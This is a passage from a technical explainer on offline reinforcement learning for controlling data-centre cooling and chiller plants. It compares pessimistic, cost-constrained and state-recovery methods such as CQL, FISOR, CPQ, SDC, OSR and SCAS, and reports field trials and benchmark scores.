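The program calculates Q from the model's internal description instead of the raw readings. The first two terms are those of TD3+BC, which balances value against a penalty for distance from the logged action. The third penalizes actions for which the forward and backward predictions disagree. Both penalties measure how unfamiliar an action is, and neither depends on how hot it would make the room, because the temperature limit appears only in the reward inside Q.

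Zhan and colleagues evaluated candidate policies on the logs and inspected their proposed commands before letting any policy control the coolers. They also averaged each command with the previous four, which prevents abrupt changes but means a sudden call for full cooling takes 20 minutes to have its full effect.

### The handover and the savings

The data centre's operator at first allowed the policy to control only 4 of the 11 coolers in room A and 4 of the 10 in room B. The PID controllers kept the rest. After that worked, the operator allowed six, and finally all of them. The table gives the energy used by the coolers as a percentage of the energy used by the servers:

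| Coolers under the learned policy | Dates in 2024 | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5–6 May | 4.3–4.4% | 6.0% |
| 4 | 7–9 May | 3.6–3.7% | 5.2% |
| 6 | 23–29 September | 3.6% | 5.1% |
| All | 30 October–12 November | 3.4% | 4.9% |

These are savings of 14% to 21%. The figure for four coolers is plausible even though the other coolers kept their old controllers. If all ten coolers in room B drew equal power, those four would have had to use about 35% less. A fan can do that by slowing about 13%, because its power varies with the cube of its speed.

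The percentages cover only the units inside the rooms, not the chillers, pumps and towers that supply them with cold water. The electricity saved is therefore less than the percentages suggest, at about 1% of the servers' consumption. The policy also tended to slow the fans and open the water valves slightly wider, which could have shifted work to the chillers. When the policy took over all the coolers, Zhan and colleagues checked for this and found that the speed of the chilled-water pumps and the temperature of the incoming water hardly changed, but they did not report the chillers' power use.

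The full-control tests took place about six months after the PID measurements they are compared with. In a better-matched comparison in room B, the policy controlled four coolers for 14 days and the PID controllers ran them for the next 14. The policy used less energy at every level of server load, so the saving is probably real.

### Two thousand hours without a violation

The policy ran for more than 2,000 hours in total, and no cold aisle exceeded the limit of 25 °C. This is good evidence that a controller trained from logs can run part of a working data centre, but weaker evidence about rare failures. If violations happened independently at a constant rate, 2,000 hours without one would still be consistent with a violation every four weeks. For much of that time the policy controlled only some of the coolers, and the two full-control runs in the table lasted about 80 hours combined.

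The record is also not enough to show that pessimism kept the rooms safe. The PID controllers stayed below 25 °C in the four-week comparison too, so staying below that temperature may have been easy. In a separate comparison of two-day periods, the cold aisles were slightly cooler under the learned policy than under PID. The learned policy saved energy by coordinating fans and valves better, without letting the room get warmer.

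Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that temperature penalties inside the reward "may not be sufficient to ensure safety under certain special conditions" and propose treating safety limits separately in future work. They also have an interest in the outcome. Four of them work for Global Data Solutions, which helped fund the research and supported the live experiments, and the team advertises on the project's website for staff to join a start-up based on this line of work.

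### The testbed comparison

Because no operator would let researchers try several unproven methods in a production room, Zhan and colleagues built a small test room with 22 servers and a single cooler, and collected 61 days of logs from it. They set a stricter cold-aisle limit of 22 °C to make the task harder. Each method controlled the cooler for six hours at each of three server loads, which averaged 4.9, 7.4 and 8.0 kilowatts.

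They compared their method with six others: the cooler's own PID controller, a model-based controller developed at Google, implicit Q-learning, CQL, a safety-oriented method called FISOR, and CCA. CCA is a version of DDPG designed for cooling, and Zhan and colleagues trained it on the logs without any correction for extrapolation error. CQL and CCA used less energy than the new method but let the aisle exceed 22 °C. The new method had no violations. (The paper also credits it with the highest efficiency at every load, which can only be true among the methods that kept to the limit.)

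Conservative Q-learning (CQL), the best-known pessimistic method, failed in the same way as a method with no pessimism. Zhan and colleagues group it with the "aggressive" baselines on the project's website. This fits the argument that low value estimates do not imply low temperatures, since CQL's penalty contains no information about temperature and its reward increases with energy savings.

The experiment is too small to prove that explanation. Each method had one six-hour run per load, or 18 hours in total, and conditions may have varied between runs. CQL might also have failed because of a badly chosen α, an inaccurate Q-network or states missing from the logs. Zhan and colleagues tuned the main setting of their own method but describe no similar tuning for CQL.

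The stricter limit may also have mattered. The team had collected the testbed logs under deliberately varied loads and settings. If those logs included many hours above 22 °C, a policy could break the new limit while staying close to the logged data.

### Safe behaviour from wrong rewards

The best evidence on the other side comes from *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, which reports that pessimistic methods can learn safe behaviour even when the reward is wrong. The researchers replaced every reward in standard datasets with zero, a random number, or its own negative, then trained about 16,000 policies using five offline methods.

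None of these false rewards gave credit for staying upright. Yet on several datasets for Hopper, the one-legged robot, policies trained on them moved forward well and stayed upright longer than the policy that produced the data. In a few cases they did better than policies trained on the true reward.

A sufficiently pessimistic program treats leaving the logged states as the worst possible outcome. If all rewards are zero, for example, a policy is penalised only for leaving the logs, so the program learns to stay within them. The researchers call this tendency a *survival instinct*. It produces good behaviour only if staying within the logs requires good behaviour. For Hopper it does, because recording stops when the robot falls. The long recordings are therefore the ones in which it hopped well, and a policy has to imitate them to stay within the logs for long.

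A small grid world shows the same mechanism. The agent had to reach a key and avoid lava, and the recording stopped whenever a run touched the lava. Jin and colleagues' pessimistic algorithm reached the key with each of the three false rewards. Plain copying failed because it also reproduced the moves in the short, bad runs.

The researchers also proved that if the logs contain only safe states, and some policy can remain within them, a sufficiently pessimistic program will find a policy that probably does so. This holds whatever the rewards are and requires no separate safety limit.

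However, the proof bounds a discounted probability of leaving the logged states, which gives later departures less weight. With γ = 0.99 and a step every five minutes, a policy that always left the logged states after exactly one day would have a discounted probability of only 0.055. The bound shrinks towards zero as the data and the pessimism increase, but an operator needs to know how small it is before relying on it.

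The effect also varied in practice. It disappeared for HalfCheetah, whose recordings all have the same length, and weakened on data from many different policies, where there are many ways to stay within the logs without doing anything useful. The two methods with proven pessimism, ATAC and PSPI, kept the robots upright longest. CQL failed almost completely on Walker2d when its rewards were false, so it may be a poor choice for a plant that relies on a strong survival instinct for protection.

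### When plant logs share the helpful bias

Logs from cautious operation often meet the main condition. In the published comparisons, the old controller kept both of Zhan and colleagues' production rooms below 25 °C, so a policy that stayed close to its behaviour would also have kept them cool. *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026) describes data from routine, rule-based control of data centres as low in diversity and narrow in coverage, which is normally a drawback but is an advantage here. The survival result may therefore explain some of the safe operation in the production rooms, and varied logs may explain some of the failure on the testbed, though nobody has tested either explanation.

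A Hopper recording ends when the robot falls, but a data centre keeps recording through an overheating incident and the recovery. Its logs therefore include hot states, and pessimism about unfamiliar states does not steer the program away from them. An engineer can remove these states before training. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* tested this approach on a set of simulated safety tasks, deleting every step that broke a limit and then running ordinary offline methods. The results were comparable with those of the best specialised safety methods, except on tasks that involved moving in a circle.

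This filtering works only for violations that a sensor recorded. If a hot spot forms between two sensors, the engineer will leave the data from that period in the logs as normal operation. If the limit later changes, the old logs may also contain many states that are no longer acceptable.

Pessimism's bias towards the logged data can even favour unsafe operation. If an electricity utility kept detailed records only when an alarm sounded, its logs would consist mostly of faults and near-faults, and a policy that stayed close to them would keep the system in or near a fault. "Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning" warns that where the data are biased against the user's intention, even the correct reward may not produce the right behaviour.

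### Separate estimates for safety limits

A more direct approach is to estimate safety separately from reward. The program trains a second critic, the *cost critic*, to predict the expected total of future violations. It then trains the policy to maximize reward while keeping that expected total below a limit.

Overestimating reward makes a bad action look good, but with cost the dangerous error is an underestimate, which makes an unsafe action look safe. Suppose running the fan at 40% causes one violation, the limit is 0.5, and the cost critic estimates 0.1 for this untried speed. The controller will treat 40% as permitted. If it searches for the action with the lowest estimated cost, it will also tend to find the largest underestimates, just as a search for the highest estimated reward finds the largest overestimates.

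A precaution designed for rewards can do harm when applied to costs. Many programs train two critics and use the lower estimate, which is pessimistic for reward but optimistic for cost. For this reason, *Constraints Penalized Q-learning for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Zhan and Zhu, 2021) used this technique for the reward critics but not for the cost critic.

Their method, CPQ, deliberately raises the estimated cost of untried actions above the limit. A generative model of the logged behaviour identifies those actions. The reward critic then trains on

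Q(s, a) ← r + γ × Q(s′, a′) if the estimated cost of a′ in s′ is within the limit

and on r alone otherwise. An unsafe or untried next action contributes nothing, which is the worst possible value in their set-up because rewards are never negative. (In the server room, where running at 80% earns −1, zero would be too generous.)

Xu and colleagues also explain why they could not reverse CQL by raising the estimated cost of everything the policy does. The policy often takes well-recorded actions, and higher cost estimates for those would rule out good behaviour. CPQ raises only the costs of untried actions, but it still classes a fan speed of 100% as unsafe along with 40%, so it can rule out untried actions that would help as well as those that would be dangerous.

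High cost estimates alone may not keep a policy safe. *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (2025) also deliberately raises cost estimates, but warns that a policy may still choose an unsafe action if its reward is very high, so it lowers the reward estimates of unsafe and untried actions as well. A common training procedure penalizes violations and adjusts the penalty according to how often the current policy breaks the limit. *Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage* (2025) notes that this requires cost estimates for every intermediate policy, including policies that the logs do not support.

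### FISOR: the worst moment instead of the average

Cost limits of this kind apply to an average, so a controller can satisfy one even if it lets a data centre overheat badly on a few days, which no operator would accept. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduces FISOR, which aims for no violations at any step.

The function h(s) is the amount by which a state s exceeds the limit, so a room at 23 °C with a limit of 25 °C has h = −2. FISOR estimates the highest value h will reach if the controller does everything it can to keep h low. If this peak is zero or less, the state is *feasible*, meaning some policy can avoid a violation from there. A state can be infeasible before any violation occurs. For example, a room at 23 °C may be heating so quickly that it would reach 26 °C even with full cooling, which makes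 its peak +1.

The program learns the peak from the logs with an update much like Bellman's:

peak(s, a) ← (1 − γ) × h(s) + γ × max(h(s), lowest peak available from s′)

With γ = 0.99, the room at 23 °C gets 0.01 × (−2) + 0.99 × 1 = 0.97, which is above zero, so the program flags the danger one step earlier. Choosing the lowest peak across all actions brings extrapolation error back. If the logged actions lead to peaks of +1 and +2 and the network estimates −3 for an untried action, the program classifies the state as safe. Zheng and colleagues warn of "severe underestimation" from such estimates. They avoid it by reversing the expectile method of implicit Q-learning so that it approaches the lowest peak among logged actions only.

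In a feasible state, the policy copies logged actions that keep the peak at or below zero, giving more weight to those with higher reward. In an infeasible state, it ignores reward and favours the actions with the smallest violation. During operation, it generates 16 candidate actions and takes the one with the lowest estimated peak.

Zheng and colleagues tested FISOR on 26 simulated robot and driving tasks, using logs that included both safe and unsafe runs. A method passed a task if its average cost stayed below a set limit:

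| Method | Tasks passed, out of 26 | Average reward score |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the logs | 0 | 0.48 |
| BCQ with a cost limit added | 0 | 0.55 |
| CPQ | 13 | 0.08 |
| FISOR | 26 | 0.35 |

Three other safety methods passed between two and eight tasks. BCQ keeps the policy close to the logged behaviour, and this version also had a cost critic. However, the logs contained violations, and BCQ exceeded the limit every time. CPQ passed half the tasks, but judging by its reward score, it often did so by doing very little.

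FISOR's result is strong, but it falls short of the method's aim of zero violations. On one task, in which a simulated car pushes a box, its average cost was 89% of the limit of 10. The average cost rounded to zero on only 7 of the 26 tasks. When Zheng and colleagues removed the goal for infeasible states, costs exceeded the limit on five of the six tasks they tested.

FISOR may lose much of its advantage when trained on the logs of a well-run plant, because it learns where the unsafe region begins from recorded violations, and cautious operators have few of those. If the temperature never exceeded its limit, every recorded sequence has a peak below zero, so FISOR will class every logged state as feasible and every logged action as safe. It then becomes ordinary weighted copying, apart from the final choice among 16 candidates.

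### Google and Trane: returning control to the old rules

Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) combined separate safety estimates with a fallback in two trials by Google, DeepMind and the building-equipment company Trane. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* describes their controller for chiller plants, which make cold water for air conditioning. One plant served a university campus, and the other served a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic.

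The controller learned partly online. It began with less than a year of records collected under the existing rules, then retrained every day on data that included its own operation, and used 5% of its decisions for exploration. Its networks learned from totals recorded over the next 15 minutes instead of bootstrapping, so errors could not spread from one value estimate to another.

Every five minutes, the program generated up to 100,000 combinations of settings that satisfied 59 fixed rules about the equipment. An ensemble of ten networks predicted the energy use of each combination and, separately, 24 quantities with limits, such as water temperatures. The program discarded a combination if

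average prediction + standard deviation of the predictions > limit

For a water temperature limited to 45 °F, it would keep a combination with a prediction of 44.6 °F and a standard deviation of 0.3 °F, but discard one with the same prediction and a standard deviation of 0.6 °F. It normally chose the remaining combination with the lowest predicted energy use, again after adding a standard deviation. Uncertainty about the limits could therefore rule out a combination, while uncertainty about energy affected only how it ranked among those that remained. Low energy use could not compensate for a predicted violation, whereas it can when both are part of one reward.

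The plant's existing rules took over if no combination remained or if the controller broke a limit by more than a tolerated amount. Staff at either company could also switch the controller off at any time. The building's management system checked each command and could change it. DeepThermal's power stations relied on human operators to reject bad advice, whereas here much of that checking was automatic.

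The list was sometimes empty because the limits contradicted one another, not because there was danger, and engineers had to work out with Trane which limits to relax. They also found that the old rules sometimes led to actions that the new controller's limits prohibited.

Each trial lasted three months, with the learned controller and the old rules generally taking alternate days. Luo and colleagues compared hours with similar weather and cooling demand, and found savings of about 9% at one site and 13% at the other. This is a fairer test than most, particularly because Trane had tuned the old rules beforehand. The learned controller sometimes exceeded its limits, about as often as the old rules did. A margin of one standard deviation is modest. If the errors follow a bell curve and the ensemble measures their spread correctly, an action right at the edge of the filter still has a 16% chance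 of breaking the limit, and choosing the cheapest of many thousands of actions may favour those near that edge.

The trials also revealed a weakness in learning safety limits from routine logs. The old rules had kept many settings constant, and Luo and colleagues found that networks trained on those records often based their predictions on the state alone. A filter built on such predictions cannot separate safe actions from unsafe ones, because in any given state it will accept or reject them all. The ensemble will not reveal the problem if all ten networks make their predictions this way.

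Luo and colleagues found the problem by changing one setting at a time and comparing the predicted effect with what engineers expected. They reduced it by choosing the inputs to each prediction more carefully. The predictions still missed some relationships, such as the effect of the number of water pumps on energy use. For these, they trained only on data from the learned controller's operation, although the old rules had produced about ten times as much. An operator who has only the old logs cannot do this.

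## What a pessimistic controller does in states the logs never contained

The server-room example has mostly had one state, normal temperature, so the only unknowns were fan speeds. Real plants also encounter conditions that nobody has recorded, such as an unprecedented heat wave or a failed water pump.

Pessimism may not protect a plant in states the logs never contained. The argument that a pessimistic controller will act cautiously there depends on three assumptions: training lowers the values of whatever the logs do not support, this lowering extends to unlogged states, and a low value makes the controller cautious. Each assumption holds in some cases and fails in others, and the third is the weakest.

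### Almost every reading is new

*Offline Reinforcement Learning with OOD State Correction and OOD Action Suppression* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) defines an unlogged state as one with zero probability density in the data. Taken literally, this definition covers nearly every state, because sensor readings are continuous. A server room at exactly 23.417 °C with a load of 7.92 kilowatts has probably never occurred before, but that hardly matters if the logs contain many states near 23.4 °C and 7.9 kilowatts.

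How far a state is from the logged ones matters, and so does whether it lies between or beyond them. Neural networks are usually much better at estimating values between data points (*interpolation*) than beyond them (*extrapolation*).

*State Deviation Correction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Shao and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner. Its starting state has 17 numbers, each drawn at random between −0.1 and 0.1, and a D4RL dataset of a million steps contains 1,000 starts. Splitting each range in half divides the possible starts into 131,072 regions, so fewer than 1% of them contain a logged start. Controllers trained on these data often run well anyway, presumably because every start is a slight variation on the same posture.

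Checking each sensor against its usual range does not separate harmless new states from dangerous ones. Suppose a server room's logs cover hot afternoons with light computing loads and cool nights with heavy ones. On a hot afternoon with a heavy load, every reading is within its usual range, but the combination is new and could overheat the room. The check also gives false alarms. If 80 readings were independent and each stayed within its usual range 99% of the time, at least one would be out of range on about 55% of ordinary time steps.

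Researchers therefore use measures that combine the readings, such as the density of the logged data around a state or the disagreement between several learned models of the plant. These measures are matters of degree, so someone has to set the threshold at which a state counts as too far from the logged data.

### What "confident" can mean

A controller could be called confident because its value estimate is high, because it gives a definite command, or because it shows no sign of uncertainty, and these don't always occur together. A TD3+BC policy outputs one exact fan speed in every state, even when that speed has a low Q-value. An operator can't infer from a low Q-value that a state is new, because a state from a well-recorded bad day can have the same value.

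Pessimism adjusts value estimates, so it changes the controller's command only if it changes which action ranks highest. It doesn't produce a warning unless someone builds one. Kai and colleagues built one into their bandwidth estimator, which switches to an older rule when its critics' estimates differ too much.

### Where training lowers values

Several methods that count as pessimistic, such as TD3+BC and implicit Q-learning, do not lower the values of untried actions. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) does, but only in logged states. In all other states, the Q-values depend on how the fitted function extrapolates from the logged data.

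The values a pessimistic controller assigns to states outside the logs could be too high. Jiang, Yao and Tan (2023), in *Contextual Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, write that conservative Q-learning (CQL) overestimates values in slightly disturbed states and that this leads the controller away from the states in the logs.

The Q-value in an unfamiliar state could also be close to average. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found that network outputs often drift towards a constant as inputs move further from the training data, and that this constant is often close to the best guess a network could make without seeing the input. For a Q-network that takes the state and action as inputs and trains on squared error, that guess is the average training target. CQL's penalty does not directly change this constant,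 because shifting every Q-value equally changes the penalty's two terms by the same amount.

In the server-room example, where CQL's values for the logged speeds settled between 6.7 and 8.1, the constant is about 7.5. A room that has lost its cooling, with a true value of perhaps −70, would look only slightly worse than a normal one. Kang and colleagues' evidence comes from prediction tasks such as recognising distorted images, and a Q-network trained on its own estimates may behave differently. But their evidence gives no reason to expect low values far from the logs.

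Methods with a learned plant model have more effect on unlogged states. COMBO lowers values along its rollouts, and MOReL sends a rollout to a heavily penalised state when its models disagree. States that appear only at the end of short rollouts can escape this pessimism, which is known as the edge-of-reach problem. The rollouts also start in logged states and follow a model fitted to the logs, so they can show what might happen after a fan slows down, but they will not include a pump failure if the logs contain none.

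### Why a low value does not produce a cautious command

Suppose the pump fails and the cooler receives much warmer water than it ever did in the logs. Each cubic metre of air now removes less heat, so the best command is full fan speed. The Q-network has no data on this state, and suppose it repeats the values for normal operation. Suppose also that pessimism works as hoped and subtracts 6 from every estimate:

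| Fan speed | Value carried over from normal operation | After subtracting 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 9 | 3 |
| 70% | 10 | 4 |
| 80% | 8 | 2 |
| 40% | 2 | −4 |

The controller still runs the fan at 70%. It takes the action with the highest value, and subtracting the same amount from every value doesn't change which action that is.

A penalty that varies with the action could be worse, because it would typically be larger for the untried speed of 100% than for 70%. Even if the network's estimate for 100% happened to be the highest, at 11, a penalty of 8 would reduce it to 3, below the value for 70%.

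*Adversarial Fine-tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control* (2025) raises a related concern about robots whose movements differ from their commands, for instance because of a fault. The logs usually contain only undisturbed actions, so a controller cannot learn from them which actions would still work in that case, and conservative training may reinforce actions that fail easily when disturbed.

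An operator could use low Q-values as an alarm and take over whenever the highest one falls below, say, 5. This would work in the table, where the highest value is 4, but not if the network's output drifts to 7.5. A more direct check compares the plant model's prediction for the next step with what happens. After the pump fails, the room warms faster than predicted, and the error is visible within a step or two whatever the Q-values are.

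### States the controller chooses and states imposed on it

Low values in unlogged states can still be useful, because they affect decisions made before the plant reaches those states. Suppose the controller can hold the room at normal temperature for a reward of 1, or save power for a reward of 2 and let the room drift into a hot, unlogged state. The normal state has an estimated value of 10, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. If the hot state also has an estimated value of 10, saving power is worth 2 + 9 = 11 and holding the temperature is worth 1 + 9 = 10, so the controller saves power. If pessimism lowers the hot state's value to 4, saving power is worth 2 + 3.6 = 5.6, so the controller holds the temperature.

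Now suppose a heat wave takes the room to the hot state whichever command the controller gives:

| Value of the hot state | Hold the temperature | Save power |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 + 9 = 10 | 2 + 9 = 11 |
| 4 | 1 + 3.6 = 4.6 | 2 + 3.6 = 5.6 |

Saving power comes first by 1 in both rows. Pessimism can keep a controller from steering into unlogged states, but it does not by itself protect against a heat wave, a power cut or a surge in demand. A plant may still come through one of these events better if it was running cautiously beforehand, but that depends on how the old operators ran it.

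Mao and colleagues list three origins of unlogged states: untried actions, chance variation in the plant or its starting state, and outside disturbances. Many cases combine these origins. For example, a controller can respond to a mild disturbance with commands that make it much worse.

### How far trained controllers stray

Mao and colleagues trained CQL and TD3+BC on a mixture of expert and half-expert data for HalfCheetah. They ran each policy, collected 50,000 states and plotted them alongside 50,000 states from the dataset. Both policies tended to reach states outside the dataset, although nothing had pushed the robot. The researchers used the value network of a TD3 agent trained online to estimate the values of these states, and the estimates were extremely low even for a good controller.

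The plots are direct evidence that pessimistic training can fail to keep a controller within the logged states. They do not show that it strayed often, because they compress many dimensions into two and give no count of the stray states. There is also no clear evidence that straying hurt performance, since TD3+BC scored 90.7 on this dataset and Mao and colleagues' own method, which stayed almost entirely within the logged states, scored 91.7.

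The drawback was much clearer in a test by Zhang and colleagues, in which a point had to move around an obstacle to reach a goal on a map 2 units wide. Every logged run started at a height of 0.8 or less, and the researchers tested the controllers from heights between 0.8 and 0.9. Controllers trained with CQL and BEAR copied the moves that had worked from the logged starts and failed the task.

Small errors can also compound. In *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained agents on 31 simulated tasks using learned models and no pessimism. One agent collected its own data, and two others learned from that data without acting. The offline agents often did worse, and their models made much larger prediction errors when the agents were run. Chen and colleagues describe a "catastrophic cycle" in which a poor action leads to an unfamiliar state, the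 model is wrong there, and the next action is also poor.

In a maze test, the online program's final route passed through places that appeared a median of 650 times in the data, compared with 55 and 37 for the two offline programs. The offline programs therefore travelled mostly through places with little data rather than none, which suggests that problems can start well before a plant reaches states missing from its logs. Giving an offline program the online program's model did not fully solve the problem, because the policy still could not learn from its own mistakes.

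### PessORL: lower values for unlogged states

PessORL, from Li, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *Dealing with the Unknown*, extends CQL's penalty from untried actions to unlogged states. It adds this term to CQL's objective:

ε × [log Σ ζ(s) × exp V(s) − average V over the logged states]

V(s) is the average Q-value of the policy's actions in state s, and the sum runs over a sample of states. To calculate ζ (zeta), the program trains an ensemble of plant models and measures how much their predictions disagree in each sampled state. A state's ζ is its share of the total disagreement.

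Suppose the sample contains a normal room with a disagreement of 0.1 and an overheated room with a disagreement of 0.9, and V is 10 for both. The overheated room receives 90% of the downward push, and only the normal room receives the upward push. If V falls to 7 for the overheated room and stays at 10 for the normal room, the overheated room's share of the downward push drops to 31%, because the exponential concentrates the push on high values.

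PessORL thus lowers values in unlogged states too, but how this improves decisions is less clear. Its Bellman updates use only log entries, where every next state is also logged. If the values were stored in a table with a separate cell for each state, lowering the value of the overheated room would never change the target for any logged action. The controller also would not learn which command cools the room, because the program trains no Bellman target there. Any benefit has to come through the weights that the network shares between states. COMBO and MOReL avoid this problem because their rollouts include steps from logged states into unlogged ones.

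Li and colleagues proved that PessORL's state values are lower bounds if ε, the weight on its state penalty, is small enough relative to α, the weight on CQL's own penalty. As written, the condition requires ε = 0, and so no state penalty, if any penalised state is absent from the logs. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody can bound the error outside the dataset once sampling error is taken into account, because there are no recorded rewards or transitions there.

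In two mazes, Li and colleagues trained on about 1,000 expert runs from a single starting point and tested from random ones. PessORL did better than CQL, BEAR and behavior cloning, which copies the logged actions. It also scored higher than CQL on 22 of 24 D4RL datasets, though many of the gains were smaller than the variation between runs. On Hopper data from a half-trained policy, PessORL scored 76 and CQL scored 63. Behavior cloning still beat both methods on several datasets with expert data, and Li and colleagues suspect that the learned values were too low.

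### Training the policy to return

Zhang and colleagues' method, state deviation correction (SDC), trains the policy itself to act in unlogged states. The program takes a logged state s and adds a little random noise to get a nearby state ŝ. A learned plant model M predicts where the policy's action would lead from ŝ, and a second model, U, predicts where the old controller would normally have gone from s. The policy then maximises its Q-values subject to

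distance between M(ŝ, π(ŝ)) and U(s) ≤ η

where the distance is the maximum mean discrepancy that BEAR uses for actions, and η (eta) is 0.05.

Suppose a fan speed of 70% holds a room at 23 °C, and each additional 10 percentage points cools it by 0.5 °C per step. The noise turns a logged state of 23 °C into 23.5 °C. The fan has to run at 80% to bring the room back to 23 °C in one step, so the policy learns to speed up the fan when the room is slightly too warm. This behavior, which an engineer would call cautious, comes from a prediction about the plant and doesn't depend on the size of the Q-values.

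SDC solved the map task on which CQL and BEAR had failed. On D4RL, Zhang and colleagues report that SDC scored 91 on Hopper data from a half-trained policy, compared with 58 for CQL, and 101 on the HalfCheetah mixture, compared with 62 for CQL.

Jiang, Yao and Tan (2023) present out-of-sample state recovery (OSR) in *Recovering from Out-of-sample States via Inverse Dynamics in Offline Reinforcement Learning*. OSR trains an *inverse dynamics model*, which takes two successive states and outputs the action that would lead from the first to the second. The policy then learns to imitate the action this model outputs for moving from the noisy state ŝ to the logged next state s′. OSR does not need to predict the plant's future states.

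The way the training data are made weakens this idea. When the program adds noise to a log entry, it changes the starting state but keeps the recorded action. In the example above, a record of 70% holding the room at 23 °C becomes a false record of 70% cooling it from 23.5 to 23 °C. Unless the logs also contain real cases of cooling from 23.5 °C, the model learns to repeat the usual command near the usual states. Much of OSR's benefit may therefore come from copying logged actions more smoothly across nearby states. On the HalfCheetah mixture, CQL scored 62, CQL with a copying term and noisy states scored 92, and OSR scored 95.

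Even so, OSR was much steadier than CQL under disturbance. The researchers trained policies on mixed half-trained and expert data and interrupted each run with up to 20 steps of random actions to imitate a push:

| Robot | CQL, undisturbed | CQL, 20-step push | SDC, undisturbed | SDC, 20-step push | OSR, undisturbed | OSR, 20-step push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 62 | 42 | 101 | 83 | 95 | 92 |
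| Walker2d | 99 | 52 | 105 | 96 | 114 | 110 |
| Hopper | 111 | 54 | 113 | 89 | 113 | 106 |

CQL lost between a third and a half of its score. Hopper is the clearest case, because the three methods were almost equal before the push. These results show that CQL's pessimism is not enough in a state imposed from outside, but it may still help there, since the comparison includes no method without pessimism.

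### SCAS: returning to good states

*Contextual Conservative Q-Learning* points out that mechanically returning to logged states may not be the best behaviour. The logs can contain bad states, such as an hour of overheating.

Mao and colleagues designed SCAS to favour the better logged states. The policy maximises the average over the logs of

(1 − λ) × Q(s, π(s)) − λ × w × (M(ŝ, π(ŝ)) − s′)²

with w = exp(α × (V(s′) − V(s))). The squared term is the distance between the predicted result of acting in the noisy state and the next state in the logs. With α = 1, the weight w is 2.7 if the plant moved to a state worth 1 more and 0.37 if it moved to one worth 1 less, so recoveries that follow improving stretches of operation count for more.

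SCAS needs no separate penalty on untried actions because it already gives a low score to any action whose predicted result is far from anything in the logs. Mao and colleagues proved that, in a simplified setting, the correction term on its own favours a policy that uses only logged actions. In their tests, SCAS's Q-values stayed close to the rewards that followed, while those of SDC and OSR grew without limit once the researchers removed the CQL penalty from both.

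SCAS used the same settings on every dataset, which suits a plant where nobody can tune by trial. Mao and colleagues report these total scores:

| Method | 12 walking and running datasets | 6 mazes |
|---|---|---|
| TD3+BC | 699 | 120 |
| CQL | 709 | 218 |
| IQL | 719 | 392 |
| SDC | 715 | 289 |
| OSR | 607 | 185 |
| SCAS | 810 | 411 |

The figure for OSR comes from runs by Mao and colleagues. The scores originally published for OSR on the same 12 tasks add up to 830, which would put OSR ahead of SCAS, so the ranking of the recovery methods is uncertain. When Mao and colleagues added strong noise to the robots' actions during operation, SCAS consistently scored higher than TD3+BC, CQL and SDC and lost less of its performance.

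### Noise reaches only nearby states

SDC, OSR and SCAS all create their unlogged states by adding noise to logged ones, so the policy practises only in the immediate surroundings of the logs. More noise would reach further, but training soon breaks down. OSR's designers varied the size of the noise, with these scores on the mixed data:

| Standard deviation of the noise | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
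|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 75 | 112 | 109 |
| 0.0001 | 88 | 112 | 113 |
| 0.001 | 95 | 113 | 114 |
| 0.01 | 82 | 17 | 83 |
| 0.1 | 34 | 20 | 17 |

The best disturbance size tested was 0.001. For a temperature in degrees Celsius, that is a thousandth of a degree, less than most sensors can detect. A plant would need different scaling, but the pattern would probably remain, because a larger disturbance makes the recorded next state a worse target. Zhang and colleagues saw the same trade-off with SDC on their map. With too little noise the policy got no training in unfamiliar states, and with too much the target was too far away to be useful.

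The proofs have a similar limit. OSR's main theorem covers only states close to a logged one. It also assumes that, under the old controller, every state has some chance of following any other in a single step. A server room violates this assumption because it does not cool from 35 °C to 23 °C in one five-minute step.

### When there is no way back

In the fan example, an overheated room at 26 °C would need a fan speed of 130% to return to 23 °C in one step. A controller could take several steps instead, but after a pump failure even full fan speed may not be enough. The plant model would not predict this because it was trained on logs in which the pump was working. A failed pump changes how the plant responds to every command, whereas a push changes a robot's position but not its dynamics.

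The controller also can't change some readings, such as the outdoor temperature, which stays outside the logged range during a heat wave whatever the fans do. A policy trained to return to familiar readings could even do harm if the state includes the cooler's power draw. Running the fans at full speed moves that reading further from normal, so the policy might avoid it even when the room needs the cooling.

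Recovery is easier where moving back is always possible. Reichlin, Marchetti and colleagues (2022), in *Back to the Manifold*, tested a recovery policy on a real robot arm that had learned from human demonstrations. It computes

command = ρ × learned action + (1 − ρ) × step towards better-recorded states

where ρ (rho) is a density estimate rescaled to between 0 and 1. In familiar positions the learned action dominates. When someone pushed the arm away, the recovery step brought it back and it could finish the task, while plain copying failed. The method relies on each command moving the hand by a known amount in a chosen direction, and a cooling plant has no command that simply moves its state to a chosen point.

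### Recent methods and industrial tests

*Variational OOD State Correction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Jiang and Tan, 2026) replaces the specific target state with a density score. Its method, DASP, rewards the policy for actions predicted to lead to well-recorded regions, but density above a threshold adds no further reward. The policy can therefore aim for any well-recorded next state. DASP averaged 89 on 15 D4RL robot datasets, compared with 76 for SCAS, but both scored 69 on mazes. It still trains on logged states with added noise.

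*RAD* (2025) tested a larger gap by removing one region of a maze from the training data and starting the robot there. Its method, which retrieves good states from the logs and uses them as targets, performed better than the competing methods. The rest of the maze was still in the logs and the robot moved as before, so there was a route back to logged states. *Beyond Penalization* (2026) also models the distribution of logged states, but mainly to judge which untried actions are worth allowing.

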